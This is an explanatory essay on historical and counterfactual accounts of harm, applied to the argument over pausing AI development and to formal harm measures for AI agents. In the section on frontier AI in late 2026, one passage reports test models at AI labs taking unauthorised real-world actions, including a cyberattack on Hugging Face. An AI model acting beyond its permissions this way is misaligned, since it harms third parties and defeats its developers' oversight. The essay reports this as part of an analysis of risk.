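# Counterfactual and historical baselines for judging whether AI development harms people

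## What is a baseline of harm, and why does it matter for AI?

Any judgement that someone is worse off depends on a point of comparison, called a baseline of harm. The baseline might be how she was doing last year, or how she would be doing now if a certain thing had not happened. These two comparisons usually give the same answer. A robbery victim has less money than he had that morning, and less than he would have had that evening if he hadn't been robbed. But the two often give different answers in the argument over whether companies should keep building more capable AI.

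People who want AI development to stop tend to say that companies are creating a danger nobody faced before they began trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. A month earlier, Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training methods at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of risking everyone's lives in a race to superintelligence (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

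The other side argues that stopping AI would deprive people of cures they would otherwise have had. In a manifesto covered by Fortune (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that slowing AI will lead to deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book against superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by pointing out that everyone also dies if nobody builds it. Some 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and he argues that superintelligence might find remedies for much of this. On the forum LessWrong, wolajacy (2026) makes the same argument in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, and adds that a pause would probably drive investors away and be hard to reverse.

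The two camps disagree about facts, above all how likely a catastrophe is, but they also use different baselines. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence with the lives people would lead without it, most of which would end within a few decades. He denies that the choice is between a risk-free baseline and a risky venture. Those who object that AI development endangers people who were safe compare it with those people's situation beforehand.

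The camps and baselines match only loosely. A critic of the companies can also use Bostrom's comparison, since someone who would have lived another forty years but dies in an AI catastrophe has lost those years under either baseline. But nobody yet has the cures that AI might produce, so halting AI would not take away anything people already had. Missing out on those cures makes people worse off only compared with what would otherwise have happened.

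### Frontier AI in late 2026

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and frontier labs are the companies that make them. Catastrophic risk is the chance of mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. By late 2026 staff at the labs were voicing this worry in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (work on making an AI system's aims match what people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, as Nolan reported. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, the typical answer for extinction or something similarly severe was 5%. These estimates are personal judgements, with no past cases to check them against. There is firmer evidence from incidents in which models under internal testing at Anthropic and OpenAI took real-world actions that nobody had authorised, including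 a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development.

Their employers are split over the pace of AI development. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all favour slower or more coordinated development in some form, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia want each company to set its own pace. Meanwhile, training continues, and in late August OpenAI began work on a model well beyond its best public one.

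In November Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, went further than a slowdown and called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs, with exemptions for narrow models such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) also reports his remark that the frontier labs, Google aside, put very few people on healthcare. If narrow medical models continue through a pause, and the labs were doing little medicine anyway, patients would lose fewer cures to the pause than Andreessen supposes. Max Hodak, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied on the same panel that enforcing a ban would take a surveillance state, a harm that counts against the pause in the same comparison. So people can agree to ask what would otherwise have happened and still disagree a great deal about the answer.

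### Harm, wellbeing and wrongdoing

Petersen (2020), in *Harm and Criminalization*, starts from the idea that one person harms another by doing something if the other is worse off in wellbeing because of it. A baseline specifies what the other person is worse off than. Immerman, in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, uses the word for the contrast case against which an account of harm measures what actually happened. Petersen suggests one reason philosophers have paid so little attention to the choice of baseline: the most obvious harms count as harms on almost any baseline, so philosophers can often discuss harm without choosing one.

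Wellbeing, or welfare, is how well a life goes for the person living it. People have long disagreed about whether it consists of pleasure, getting what one wants, or goods such as health and friendship, but the problem of the baseline arises on any of these views. As Petersen points out, it also arises for someone who measures harm in lost autonomy.

Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, separates two questions that people treat as one in ordinary speech. Suppose Ann throws a stone and breaks Bob's nose. We can ask whether Bob is in a harmed state and whether Ann harmed him. We can answer the first question without answering the second, because Bob's nose is broken whatever caused it. Disputes about AI companies are mostly about the second kind of question, whether a company harmed someone.

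Harm in some respect also differs from harm overall. A footballer who twists her ankle while scoring an important goal suffers a *pro tanto* harm, meaning a harm in one respect that other benefits may outweigh. If the goal earns her a bonus, she may well be better off overall. AI will seldom affect anyone in only good or only bad ways. A system that ends a radiographer's career and later finds the drug that saves her life has harmed her pro tanto but very probably benefited her overall. The claim that AI "harms people" is therefore ambiguous unless the speaker specifies which kind of harm they mean.

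Harming someone is also different from wronging them, which means treating them in a way that gives them a justified complaint. In Immerman's example, a candidate who makes a devastating point in a debate harms her opponent without doing anything wrong. Unruh describes a lorry driver who takes every precaution but still runs over a child who jumps into the road. The driver harms the child but may deserve no blame. Conversely, in a case Petersen takes from Derek Parfit, Peter's reckless driving breaks Paul's leg, and Paul therefore misses a flight that crashes. Peter did Paul no harm overall, but his driving was still reckless. An AI developer might likewise harm people with good justification, or act recklessly and leave everyone better off by luck.

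### Before, after and otherwise

On the counterfactual account, an event harms a person if they would have been better off had it not happened. On the historical account, an event harms a person if it makes them worse off than they were before it.

Zhou (2024), in *What it means for an event to harm*, compares the two baselines and defends the historical one, which other writers call temporal. The counterfactual account has long been more prominent. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, defines it exactly for overall harm, comparing how the person actually fares with how she fares in the closest possible world where the event does not occur. That world is roughly the situation most like the real one apart from the missing event and its effects. The historical account must require that the event cause the person's decline, because otherwise a doctor would harm every dying patient who kept declining during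 treatment. Both accounts face serious counterexamples.

A numerical example shows where the historical and counterfactual baselines differ. One woman's wellbeing has three scores out of 100: its level before an event, its level after the event, and the level it would have had at that later time without the event. In this example, the event causes any change between the first two scores.

| Event | Before | After | Otherwise | Historical account | Counterfactual account |
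|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI translation service takes her clients | 70 | 60 | 80 | Harm | Harm |
| An AI agent loses part of her savings | 70 | 60 | 50 | Harm | No harm |
| A government pauses AI research | 70 | 75 | 90 | No harm | Harm |
| An AI system finds her tumour early | 70 | 75 | 60 | No harm | No harm |

The translator has lost clients, and because her business was growing, she would otherwise have had a better year than the last. She is harmed on both accounts, since she is 10 points worse off than she was and 20 points worse off than she would have been.

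In the savings case, a developer released an AI agent that made an expensive mistake with a user's money. If the developer hadn't released it, she would have used a less careful rival's agent and lost more. The release left her 10 points worse off than she was before, but 10 points better off than she would have been without it, so it counts as a harm only on the historical account. People inside the labs similarly compare their conduct with what rivals would do. Coxon described Anthropic's staff as locked into a race by the theory that no competitor would act as responsibly as they would.

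In the pause case, she has a chronic illness that ordinary medicine eases a little, raising her from 70 to 75. Without the pause, an AI-designed drug would have cured her and brought her to 90. She is better off than she was but 15 points below where she would have been, so the pause harms her only on the counterfactual account. Andreessen's complaint is about cases like this. The early diagnosis, by contrast, leaves her better off on both comparisons.

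In the table, the size of a historical harm is the score before the event minus the score after it. The size of a counterfactual harm is the score there would otherwise have been minus the score after, and on either account a result of zero or less means no harm. The accounts can disagree about whether there is a harm only when the score after the event lies between the other two scores or equals one of them. The further apart someone puts "before" and "otherwise", the more room there is for disagreement. This partly explains why AI divides people so sharply. People who expect enormous gains from AI put "otherwise" far above the present, so they can count a delay as a large harm even if everybody's life slowly improves during it.

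We can use records to establish, at least roughly, how people fared before a change, but we can only estimate how they would fare otherwise. For superintelligence, those estimates range from the end of ageing to human extinction.

Neither account has won general agreement. Beckers and colleagues quote the philosopher Ben Bradley, who in 2012 surveyed attempts to explain the nature of harm and found "a mess". Alastair Norcross, whose view Eggleston sets out and criticises in *Some Acts Really Harm*, rejects the idea that an act simply harms someone. He holds that we can say only whether an act turns out better or worse for a person than a particular alternative. On this view, the pause is worse for the patient than continued research and better for her than, say, a ban on all medicine, and there is no further fact about whether it harms her.

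### Why harm carries weight

The choice of baseline matters largely because most people think that harming someone takes more justification than failing to benefit them. It would matter much less if harms were simply weighed against benefits. For example, a thief who takes a bicycle owes the owner a bicycle, but a neighbour who considers giving away his own and then keeps it owes nobody anything. According to Unruh, people generally have a claim to compensation for losses of welfare but not for benefits they never received.

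Philosophers have more often discussed a closely related idea, the difference between doing harm and allowing it. Fischer, in *The Indispensability Argument for the Doing/Allowing Asymmetry*, traces the modern debate to Philippa Foot's 1967 article and states the principle that, other things equal, doing harm is harder to justify than allowing the same harm to occur. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* includes a test case from Frances Kamm, in which a runaway trolley is heading for five people and a bystander could turn it onto a track where five others stand. Almost everyone thinks the bystander must leave the trolley alone, but if doing and allowing harm weighed the same, the bystander could just as well toss a coin. Warren Quinn explains this judgment by arguing that people have both a right against being killed and a right to be saved, and that the first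 takes much more to override.

Doing good does not seem to have the special moral weight that doing harm has. Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh (2025), in *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, cite an argument for this by Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill. If it is right, a benefit does not automatically cancel a harm of the same size. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results alone, reject this asymmetry. They give equal weight to a patient who dies for lack of a cure and a patient killed by a machine, and ask which policy leads to fewer deaths.

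Both sides of the AI dispute rely on the presumption against harming. The commentator Zvi (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, writes that anyone helping to build a thing that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. When Andreessen talks of murder, he applies the same presumption to the people who would stop AI, so that they are the ones who need a reason. The counterfactual account supports part of his charge, since a patient who dies of a disease during the pause is worse off than she would have been without it, although it remains open whether those who impose the pause do that harm or only allow it. The historical account does not support even that part, because the disease kills her and the pause takes away nothing she had.

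## How does the counterfactual account measure harm?

On the counterfactual account, the size of a harm is the gap between the life a person actually has and the life she would have had if the event had not happened. Pitcovski and Peet (2022), in *Counterfactuals, indeterminacy, and value*, measure this gap with totals. They add up everything that is good or bad for a person S in the actual world, do the same for the nearest possible world without the event E, and compare the two sums. If V stands for such a total, then

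harm of E to S = V(nearest world without E) − V(actual world)

and a negative result means that E benefited S.

The idea of a nearest world comes from the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, who used it to explain what makes statements about "what would have happened" true. The nearest world without a certain car crash has the same history as ours until just before the crash. The crash then doesn't happen, and everything afterwards follows the same laws of nature. If a man dies in an accident at fifty, as Northcott (2015) explains in *Harm and Causation*, we ask how he would have fared without that accident. He would probably have had some more years of ordinary life, so we compare his death with that life rather than with immortality or the best life he could have had.

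The account also depends on what counts as the same event. If a man's death at noon and his death one second later were different events, the nearest world without the noon death would be one where he dies a second later. Hardly any death would then harm anyone. Pitcovski (2022), in *Explaining Harm*, notes that defenders of the account therefore have to treat a slightly later death as the same death.

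### Death and blocked recoveries

The account's main attraction is that it explains why death is bad for the person who dies. On this account, an event can harm someone without causing her pain or some other bad condition. If a woman dies at twenty and death is simply the end of her existence, she is in no bad condition afterwards, but as Pitcovski explains, the harm is what she missed. If the rest of her life would have added 40 points to her total, her death harmed her by 40.

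The philosopher Matthew Hanser objects that a dead person has no level of wellbeing, not even zero, so there is nothing to compare. Northcott replies that being dead has a value of zero, noting that people talk of someone being "better off dead" and that happy people want to go on living. The objection is also weaker against a comparison of whole lives, since the years after death add nothing to the total.

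The counterfactual account also counts blocking a recovery as harm. In an example Northcott uses, someone stops a surgeon from operating on a blind patient whom the operation would have cured. The patient's sight hasn't changed, but most people would say that whoever stopped the surgeon harmed the patient. On the counterfactual account, this is because the patient would otherwise be able to see. Anyone who says that a pause in AI research harms the patients it deprives of a cure is making the same kind of comparison.

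The account is less reliable when we want to know how much harm one event in a chain did. Pitcovski imagines a conquered town that must execute one inhabitant by midnight or have everyone tortured for life. The town holds a lottery, Joseph loses, and the executioners give him a massive dose of a poison that causes terrible pain before it kills him. We want to know how bad Joseph's death was for him, apart from the pain that came before it. The nearest world in which he doesn't die is probably one where somebody else loses the lottery. In that world he also escapes the pain, so the account wrongly adds the pain to the harm of his death. If we instead suppose that he takes the poison and somehow survives, the town has executed nobody by midnight and the army tortures him with everyone else, so the account implies that his death benefited him. Pitcovski concludes that the account fails. A defender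 could answer that in practice we care about the poisoning and the death together, which the account measures well enough, but that doesn't tell us how bad the death was on its own.

### A second killer in waiting

Preemption is a better-known difficulty. It occurs when one cause brings about a result that a second cause would otherwise have brought about. In a case from Immerman's *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, a hitman and his rival Rivaille both have orders to kill a politician called Paul. The hitman kills Paul, knowing that Rivaille would otherwise have done it. In the nearest world without this killing, Rivaille kills Paul, so Paul is no better off, and the counterfactual account implies that the hitman did him no harm. An AI company whose rivals would have built the same system can appeal to preemption too.

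Overdetermination is similar to preemption, except that both causes operate. Suppose the hitman and Rivaille fire at the same moment and either bullet would have been enough to kill Paul. He would still have died if only one of them had fired, so on the counterfactual account neither shot harmed him. Neil Feit, who defends a version of the account, calls such verdicts "disastrous results". Ben Bradley thinks these and other problems are serious enough that moral theory should do without the notion of harm.

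Immerman keeps the counterfactual comparison but changes the baseline to how a person would have fared if you had done nothing to them. On his account, you harm them by leaving them below that level. He starts from a case by Alastair Norcross in which Knight chokes Phil. Knight has been practising anger management, and if he hadn't choked Phil he would have dismembered him. On the standard account, we compare the choking with the dismemberment, so Knight doesn't harm Phil. Immerman compares it with Knight leaving Phil alone, so the harm is serious. His baseline also avoids the opposite mistake of counting a benefit as a harm. The standard account implies that I harm a sad friend by cheering her up with kind words if I would otherwise have bought her a meal she'd have liked even more.

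"Nothing" needs interpretation, because almost everything we do affects other people a little. Breathing in a shared room, for example, uses up some of the oxygen. Immerman suggests that doing nothing to a person could mean doing virtually nothing to them, or neither harming nor benefiting them. The second reading would be circular, because it would explain harm in terms of harm.

But Paul's case differs from Phil's. The threat to Phil comes entirely from Knight, so it disappears if Knight does nothing. If the hitman does nothing, Rivaille still shoots, so the hitman again didn't harm Paul. Immerman accepts this result. He compares the hitman with a passer-by who pushes a pedestrian out of the way of one car and unknowingly into the path of another. He thinks the passer-by didn't harm her, since she was about to die anyway, and that it would be strange to treat the hitman differently. But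 one could equally say that the passer-by did harm her but isn't to blame.

When several agents are involved, Immerman also tests whether their actions together caused harm. Suppose two murderers work together, and one drugs a witness while the other stabs him. Either acting alone would have given the witness a more painful death, so each made things better for him, given what the other was going to do. If neither had acted, he would have lived, so the two actions together harmed him. Immerman leaves open whether each action was also harmful on its own.

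Pitcovski sets out Feit's plural account, which turns this thought into a general criterion. Roughly, a group of events harms a person by some amount if she would have been better off by that amount had none of them happened, and no smaller group within it makes the same difference. This works for the two simultaneous bullets, which together harm Paul although neither does alone. When only the hitman fires, the group has to consist of his shot and Rivaille's readiness to shoot, because Paul survives only if we remove both. By this criterion, Paul was harmed, but the man who shot him and the man who only stood ready to shoot have the same role in the harm.

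Northcott takes a different route, through causation. He argues that claims about causes always involve contrasts, even when nobody states them. Socrates' sipping hemlock rather than wine caused his death, but his sipping hemlock rather than gulping it did not. A person suffers harm, on this view, when two conditions hold:

- an event c, rather than some contrasting event c*, causes an outcome e rather than e*;
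- e leaves the person worse off than e* would have.

On Northcott's account, the causal claim means that if the alternative event c* had happened, the alternative outcome e* would have followed. The same event can therefore be a harm compared with one alternative but not another, and the conversational context determines which alternative matters. For example, Knight's choking of Phil harms Phil compared with leaving him alone but benefits him compared with dismembering him. Immerman objects that almost any act then counts as a harm relative to some alternative. Giving a poor man $100 would count as a harm compared with giving him $200.

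If the contrast to the hitman's shot is that he doesn't fire, Rivaille kills Paul anyway, and the account implies that the shot did no harm. We could choose a contrast in which neither man fires, but that removes more than the hitman's action. Northcott argues that our judgements about preemption are too unsteady to refute a theory, though he doesn't claim to have solved the problem. When a loan shark breaks a shopkeeper's legs just before some hired thugs would have done it, people say that the loan shark harmed him. But suppose a hotel guest returns an unused drink coupon and the receptionist gives it to a new arrival, who uses it and falls ill from the drink. The receptionist had plenty of other coupons to give him. Here people say that the departing guest did not harm the new one, even though the cases have the same structure. This shows that people respond to more than structure. But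 hardly anyone doubts that the loan shark harmed the shopkeeper, and a theory that implies otherwise still needs to be reconciled with that judgement.

### Keeping the golf clubs

Another objection is that the account counts some harmless acts as harmful. Suppose Batman buys golf clubs to give to Robin, but then decides to keep them. Robin would have been happier with the clubs, so on the counterfactual account Batman harmed him by keeping them. Most people would say that Batman only failed to benefit Robin.

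The objection applies to fewer cases than it may seem to, because under the counterfactual account, missing out on a benefit is a harm only if the person would otherwise have received it, as Robin would have. Feit points out, as Pitcovski and Peet report, that if I pass you in the street and say hello, I haven't harmed you by not giving you $100, since I wouldn't have given it to you if I'd kept quiet either.

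Some defenders reply that keeping the clubs is only the absence of an event. Immerman changes the story so that Batman gives the clubs to the Joker instead. Batman has then clearly done something, but it still doesn't seem to harm Robin. On Immerman's own account, Batman harms Robin in neither version, because Robin is no worse off than if Batman had done nothing to him. The drawback is that neglect no longer counts as a harm. Someone who adopts a dog and then ignores it leaves it no worse off than if he had done nothing to it. Immerman accepts this and says that neglect can be a terrible wrong without being a harm.

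Northcott uses expectations to choose the relevant contrast. Suppose a friend promises to water my plants while I'm away but forgets, and the plants die. They would have lived if either the friend or the Queen of England had watered them, but only the friend was supposed to, so "watered them" is the relevant contrast only for the friend.

We also have to distinguish withholding a benefit from intercepting one. Pitcovski and Peet describe a man who plans to surprise a friend with a concert ticket. If he changes his mind, many people feel that the friend hasn't suffered a harm. If a thief steals the ticket before he can give it, the thief has harmed the friend, even though the friend never had the ticket in either case. A company that drops its own medical project resembles the man who changes his mind. A government that stops other people's medical research looks more like the thief, at least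 in this respect.

### When nothing settles what would have happened

The formula at the start requires a single nearest world without the event. Pitcovski and Peet argue that there usually isn't one. Ruth is driving through a wood and has decided to toss a coin at the next junction to choose which way to turn. If she turns right she will very probably find treasure, and if she turns left a gang will very probably enslave her. She dies suddenly before she gets there. The worlds where she survives and turns right are just as near as those where she survives and turns left. If the treasure would make the rest of her life worth 5 and the gang would make it worth −5, her death is somewhere between a harm of 5 and a benefit of 5, and no further fact settles where in that range it falls.

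Pitcovski and Peet think it reasonable to say that some events have a range of values, but they worry that, on some leading interpretations of quantum physics, nearly every event has an enormous range. A dropped ball has a minute chance of hanging in the air. Likewise, if a woman who died at twenty had lived, there is a minute chance that some freak event in her brain would have left her in agony for life. If the rest of her life is worth 2, 4, 6 and −10 in four equally near worlds where she survives, her death is anything from a harm of 6 to a benefit of 10. Worlds like the last one are nearly always available, so hardly any event definitely harms anyone.

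One can respond by keeping the freak worlds out of the comparison. Some philosophers hold that a single world just is the nearest, as a brute fact, and it will almost certainly be an ordinary one. Others look only at what happens in most of the near worlds, or treat a world as more distant if something bizarre happens in it. Pitcovski and Peet argue that all of these break down when something bizarre happens in the actual world. Their example uses totals for a whole life:

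- A man's life is heading for a total of −100, until a process begins that would raise it to 150.
- An event E stops the process. But E also makes possible a freak occurrence worth 300, so his total is 200.

E benefited him by 50, since he has 200 with it and would otherwise have had 150. If E had not happened, we would measure the effect of its absence by comparing his total of 150 with his total in the nearest worlds where E does happen. Those worlds don't contain the freak occurrence, because we have ruled such things out, and his total in them is −100. So the absence of E would have benefited him by 250, five times as much as E did, although he is better off with E than without it. Anyone who chose between E and its absence by picking the greater benefit would choose wrongly.

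Freak events also happen outside thought experiments. In December 2020 South Africa's national lottery drew the numbers 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, and twenty people held winning tickets. Pitcovski and Peet lean towards giving up the counterfactual account, but they admit that no rival explains the harm of death as well as it does. In practice, cases like Ruth's cause more trouble than quantum cases. Someone who asks what a patient would lose from a pause in AI research has to consider futures where AI cures her and futures where it kills her, and neither kind is far-fetched.

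### Measuring harm with probabilities

Computer scientists who want machines to avoid harming people need a definition that works when they are unsure what would have happened. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, put the counterfactual account into mathematical form. Suppose an agent takes action *a* and the outcome is *y*. Choose a default action to compare it with. For each outcome *y\** that the default might have produced, take its probability given what actually happened. Multiply that by the amount of utility (the value to the person affected) that she has lost, and count the loss as zero if *y\** would have been no better for her. Then add up the results:

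harm = Σ P(*y\** under the default, given *a* and *y*) × max{0, U(*y\**) − U(*y*)}

Benefit is the same sum with the two utilities swapped. We calculate an action's expected harm before taking it by averaging the harm over its possible outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that an action's expected benefit minus its expected harm equals its expected utility minus that of the default.

Their main example concerns a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. A mild treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the others, who live or die as if untreated. A strong treatment cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction. Under the mild treatment, half of the 40% it doesn't help recover anyway, so 80% of patients recover in total. The strong treatment has the same recovery rate. Richens and colleagues assume that a patient's natural ability to fight off the disease has no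 connection with whether either treatment works on her. On that assumption, 100 patients would fare as follows:

| Result | Mild treatment | Strong treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Recover, and would have recovered untreated | 50 | 40 |
| Recover, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Die, and would have died untreated | 20 | 10 |
| Die, but would have recovered untreated | 0 | 10 |

If recovery counts as 1, death counts as 0, and the default is no treatment, the expected harm is the share of patients who die with treatment but would have recovered without it. This is 0 for the mild treatment and 0.1 for the strong one. The expected benefit is the share who recover with treatment but would have died without it, which is 0.3 for the mild treatment and 0.4 for the strong one. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 in both cases, which matches the rise in the recovery rate from 0.5 to 0.8. Recovery rates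 alone show no difference between the treatments, but doctors prefer the mild one because it never kills a patient who would have lived.

The figure of 0.1 depends on the assumption about natural resistance, which a clinical trial can't confirm because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. The strong treatment's harm would be 0 if everyone allergic to it would have died of the disease anyway, and 0.2 if they would all have recovered. The recovery rates would be the same in both cases, so we need a causal model of how the disease and the treatments work as well as data on who recovered.

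Richens and colleagues use the measure to make an agent averse to harm. They multiply the harm by a number λ and subtract the result from the utility that the agent tries to maximise. An agent with λ above zero chooses the mild treatment. In a model of doses of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, they found that a slightly lower dose could cut expected harm by 90% while reducing the drug's effect by only 2%.

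Richens and colleagues also imagine an AI assistant that manages an investment for Alice. It can multiply her stake by up to 20, cancel the investment, or make a trade that adds $10 whatever the market does. An assistant that maximises her expected return multiplies the stake by 20, so a loss of $100 becomes a loss of $2,000. One that penalises variation in her returns never makes the trade, although the trade can only help her, and may cancel the investment instead. A sufficiently harm-averse assistant makes the trade, because it distinguishes losses it causes from losses the market would have caused anyway. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, any objective that scores only actions and outcomes will lead to needlessly harmful choices after some change in the environment.

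All of these numbers depend on the default. If the strong treatment is standard practice and we make it the default, the expected harm of the mild treatment rises from 0 to 0.16, because 20 in 100 patients die under the mild treatment and the strong treatment would have saved 80% of them. If the mild treatment is the default, a doctor who gives no treatment does an expected harm of 0.3. Likewise, Batman does no harm by keeping the golf clubs if keeping them is his default. For a shop assistant whose customer has already paid for a set, the natural default is to hand them over, so keeping them is a harm. Richens and colleagues say they provide no general method for choosing the default, and they regard the freedom to choose it as an advantage.

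Preemption requires another choice. In an example from Richens and colleagues, Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs a moment before Eve would have done so. The basic formula gives a harm of zero. To correct this, Richens and colleagues block the path by which Alice's action affects Eve's. They ask what would have happened if Alice had not robbed Bob and Eve had still stolen nothing, as she did in reality. Bob would have kept his clubs, so Alice harmed him. The same method would imply that the hitman harmed Paul. But it would also imply that someone who cannot rescue a prisoner harms him by shooting him dead to spare him death by torture. In that case, Richens and colleagues leave the path open and find no harm. The robbery and the mercy killing have the same causal structure, so the person using the formula must decide which effects to count.

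### Causes and default outcomes

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object to that freedom and build their definition on a general theory of causation instead. They also replace the default action with a default utility *d*, a level of wellbeing below which an outcome can count as harmful. An action harms a person if it meets two conditions:

- H1: the actual outcome is worse for her than *d*.
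- H2: the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

H2 depends mostly on the theory of causation. To test whether an action caused an outcome, we change the action and see whether the outcome changes, but we may hold other facts fixed as they actually were. In the preemption case, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits him. The cannonball would have killed him if he had still been alive, but it did not. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives. The heart attack therefore caused his death and, if *d* is the value of being alive, harmed him. In the hitman case, we hold fixed that Rivaille never fired, so the killing counts as a harm.

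But the same approach gives an implausible result in a counterexample from Richens and colleagues. An officer doesn't try to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter then shoots the soldier dead. If the officer had tried, a different sharpshooter would have killed the soldier. If we hold fixed that this second sharpshooter didn't fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so the officer counts as having harmed a man he could not have saved.

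Beckers and colleagues use H1 to deal with failures to benefit. Robin had no reason to expect golf clubs, so the default *d* is the value of having none. His outcome doesn't fall below *d*, so Batman did not harm him. If Robin had been Batman's caddy for years and received a new set every season, *d* would be higher and Batman would have harmed him. Similarly, a waiter whose customer leaves no tip is harmed in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. These examples all have the same causal structure and differ only in the default.

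Default outcomes and default actions can lead to different verdicts. Suppose a doctor correctly prescribes a standard drug and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than her illness. If the default action is to follow the guidelines, the doctor did no harm on the formula of Richens and colleagues, because he took the default. Beckers and colleagues think he obviously did harm, and a default utility lets them say so. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a point of comparison and need not be what the doctor ought to have done, so one can choose "no treatment" as the default and find the harm. They also object that default utilities can miss harm. Suppose a thief takes money from Bob and a kind colleague replaces it. If the default utility *d* is what Bob began with, H1 fails because he is back where he started, and the theft counts as harmless.

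Beckers and colleagues call a harm strict if it also meets a third condition, H3, which requires that the alternative action would not actually have turned out worse for the person. They apply it to a self-driving car that will hit a stationary vehicle on a motorway in eight seconds. The manufacturer assumes that a driver needs ten seconds to take control, so the car steers into the safety fence and injures the driver, Bob. If no injury scores 1, hitting the fence 0.5 and hitting the vehicle 0, and the default is no injury, then the car harmed Bob, because he is below the default and steering into the fence caused his injury. It didn't strictly harm him if its only alternative was to carry on and crash. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and that he would have swerved safely around the vehicle. If we add that option to the model and believe him, the car strictly harmed him.

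Beckers and colleagues don't try to settle that argument, and they give no general method for choosing *d*. They describe a hospital whose AI system reads brain scans more accurately than doctors overall but sometimes misses a tumour that surgeons could have removed. A patient dies after such a mistake, and everyone agrees that a human reader would probably have caught the tumour. The family compares his death with the life he would have had under a human reader. The hospital replies that using the system is the best policy, and that the only fair comparison is with outcomes possible under that policy.

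## How does the historical account measure harm?

The historical account measures harm by subtracting a person's wellbeing after an event from her wellbeing before it. Because it compares two conditions she was actually in, nobody has to decide which possible world is nearest or which action is the default. Unruh adds that a lasting loss is worse than a brief one, and illustrates this with a deliberately simple measure on which someone whose wellbeing falls from 100 to 50 for ten years suffers a harm of 50 × 10 = 500.

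Few philosophers accept this comparison. Zhou (2021) defends it in *What it means to suffer harm*, while calling it "the most unpopular account" of harm.

### A patient who declines anyway

The simple version of the historical account measures harm only by whether a person is worse off after an event than before. Immerman describes a patient whose disease makes him feel steadily worse. His doctor gives him a treatment that slows the decline but doesn't stop it. He is worse off after the treatment than before, so the simple version wrongly implies that the treatment harmed him. The comparison mixes the effects of the treatment with those of the disease. Medical researchers avoid this mistake by comparing treated patients with untreated ones.

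The causal version also requires the event to cause the decline. Here the disease, not the treatment, causes it, so the doctor does no harm. Unruh reaches the same conclusion by separating the patient's condition from the doctor's action. The patient suffers harm because he is worse off than he was, but it doesn't follow that the doctor harmed him.

Both replies avoid the conclusion that the doctor harmed her patient, but neither explains how she helped him. If benefit is defined in the same way as harm, an event benefits someone only by making him better off than he was before, and the treatment never does that for this patient. To see that it helped, we have to compare his decline with how fast he would have declined without it. An AI-designed drug that slowed ageing without stopping it would likewise not count as a benefit on a purely historical comparison.

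### Two fires

The causal version handles preemption much better. Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, starts from a 1927 Wisconsin case in which two fires joined and burned down a house. In his variation, A's fire reaches the house alone because it has used up the fuel in the path of the other fire, which would otherwise have arrived at exactly the same moment. The owner is never worse off than he would have been without A's fire. But he had a house and A's fire destroyed it, and Perry thinks it indisputable that A harmed him.

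Perry claims that a person suffers harm only if something causes one of her interests to fall below its earlier level. He rejects a compromise that would also require her to be worse off than she would otherwise have been, because it would clear A of causing harm. But he doesn't count every decline as a harm, since some may be too slight and others affect interests that matter only because they protect more basic ones.

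The verdict on A depends on what "cause" means. If a fire causes the loss only when the house would have survived without it, A's fire did not cause the loss, because the second fire would have destroyed the house anyway. Zhou therefore assumes that simple counterfactual theories of causation are false, and otherwise relies on common-sense judgements about what caused what. Perry favours a theory on which a cause is a necessary part of some set of conditions that is enough to produce the effect. A's fire, the dry ground and the wooden walls were together enough to destroy the house, but the ground and walls were not enough without the fire. On this theory we may still need counterfactual reasoning to find the cause, but not to decide whether the result was bad for the owner. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2022) criticise such accounts on other grounds in *Causal Accounts of Harming*, but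 grant that the accounts appear well equipped to deal with the main problems of the counterfactual account.

Perry also separates harm from compensation. An 1880 British judgment set the rule that damages should put the injured person where she would have been without the wrong. Under that rule, someone who burns down a house just before a fire started by lightning would have reached it may owe the owner almost nothing. But in the Wisconsin case, the court held that a person who wrongfully starts one fire must pay in full if somebody else wrongfully started the other. Perry admits he isn't satisfied with his own defence of the counterfactual rule, but he treats how much is owed as a question of fairness between the parties, which arises once we know that one has harmed the other.

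### Recoveries that never come

The philosopher Nils Holtug imagines someone whose pain is about to go away when another person makes sure it continues. The victim is in no more pain than before, but the other person has clearly harmed him. In a milder example from Rabenberg's *Harm* (2015), Bob's cold will clear up today unless the room gets warmer, but somebody turns up the heating and the germs survive for another day.

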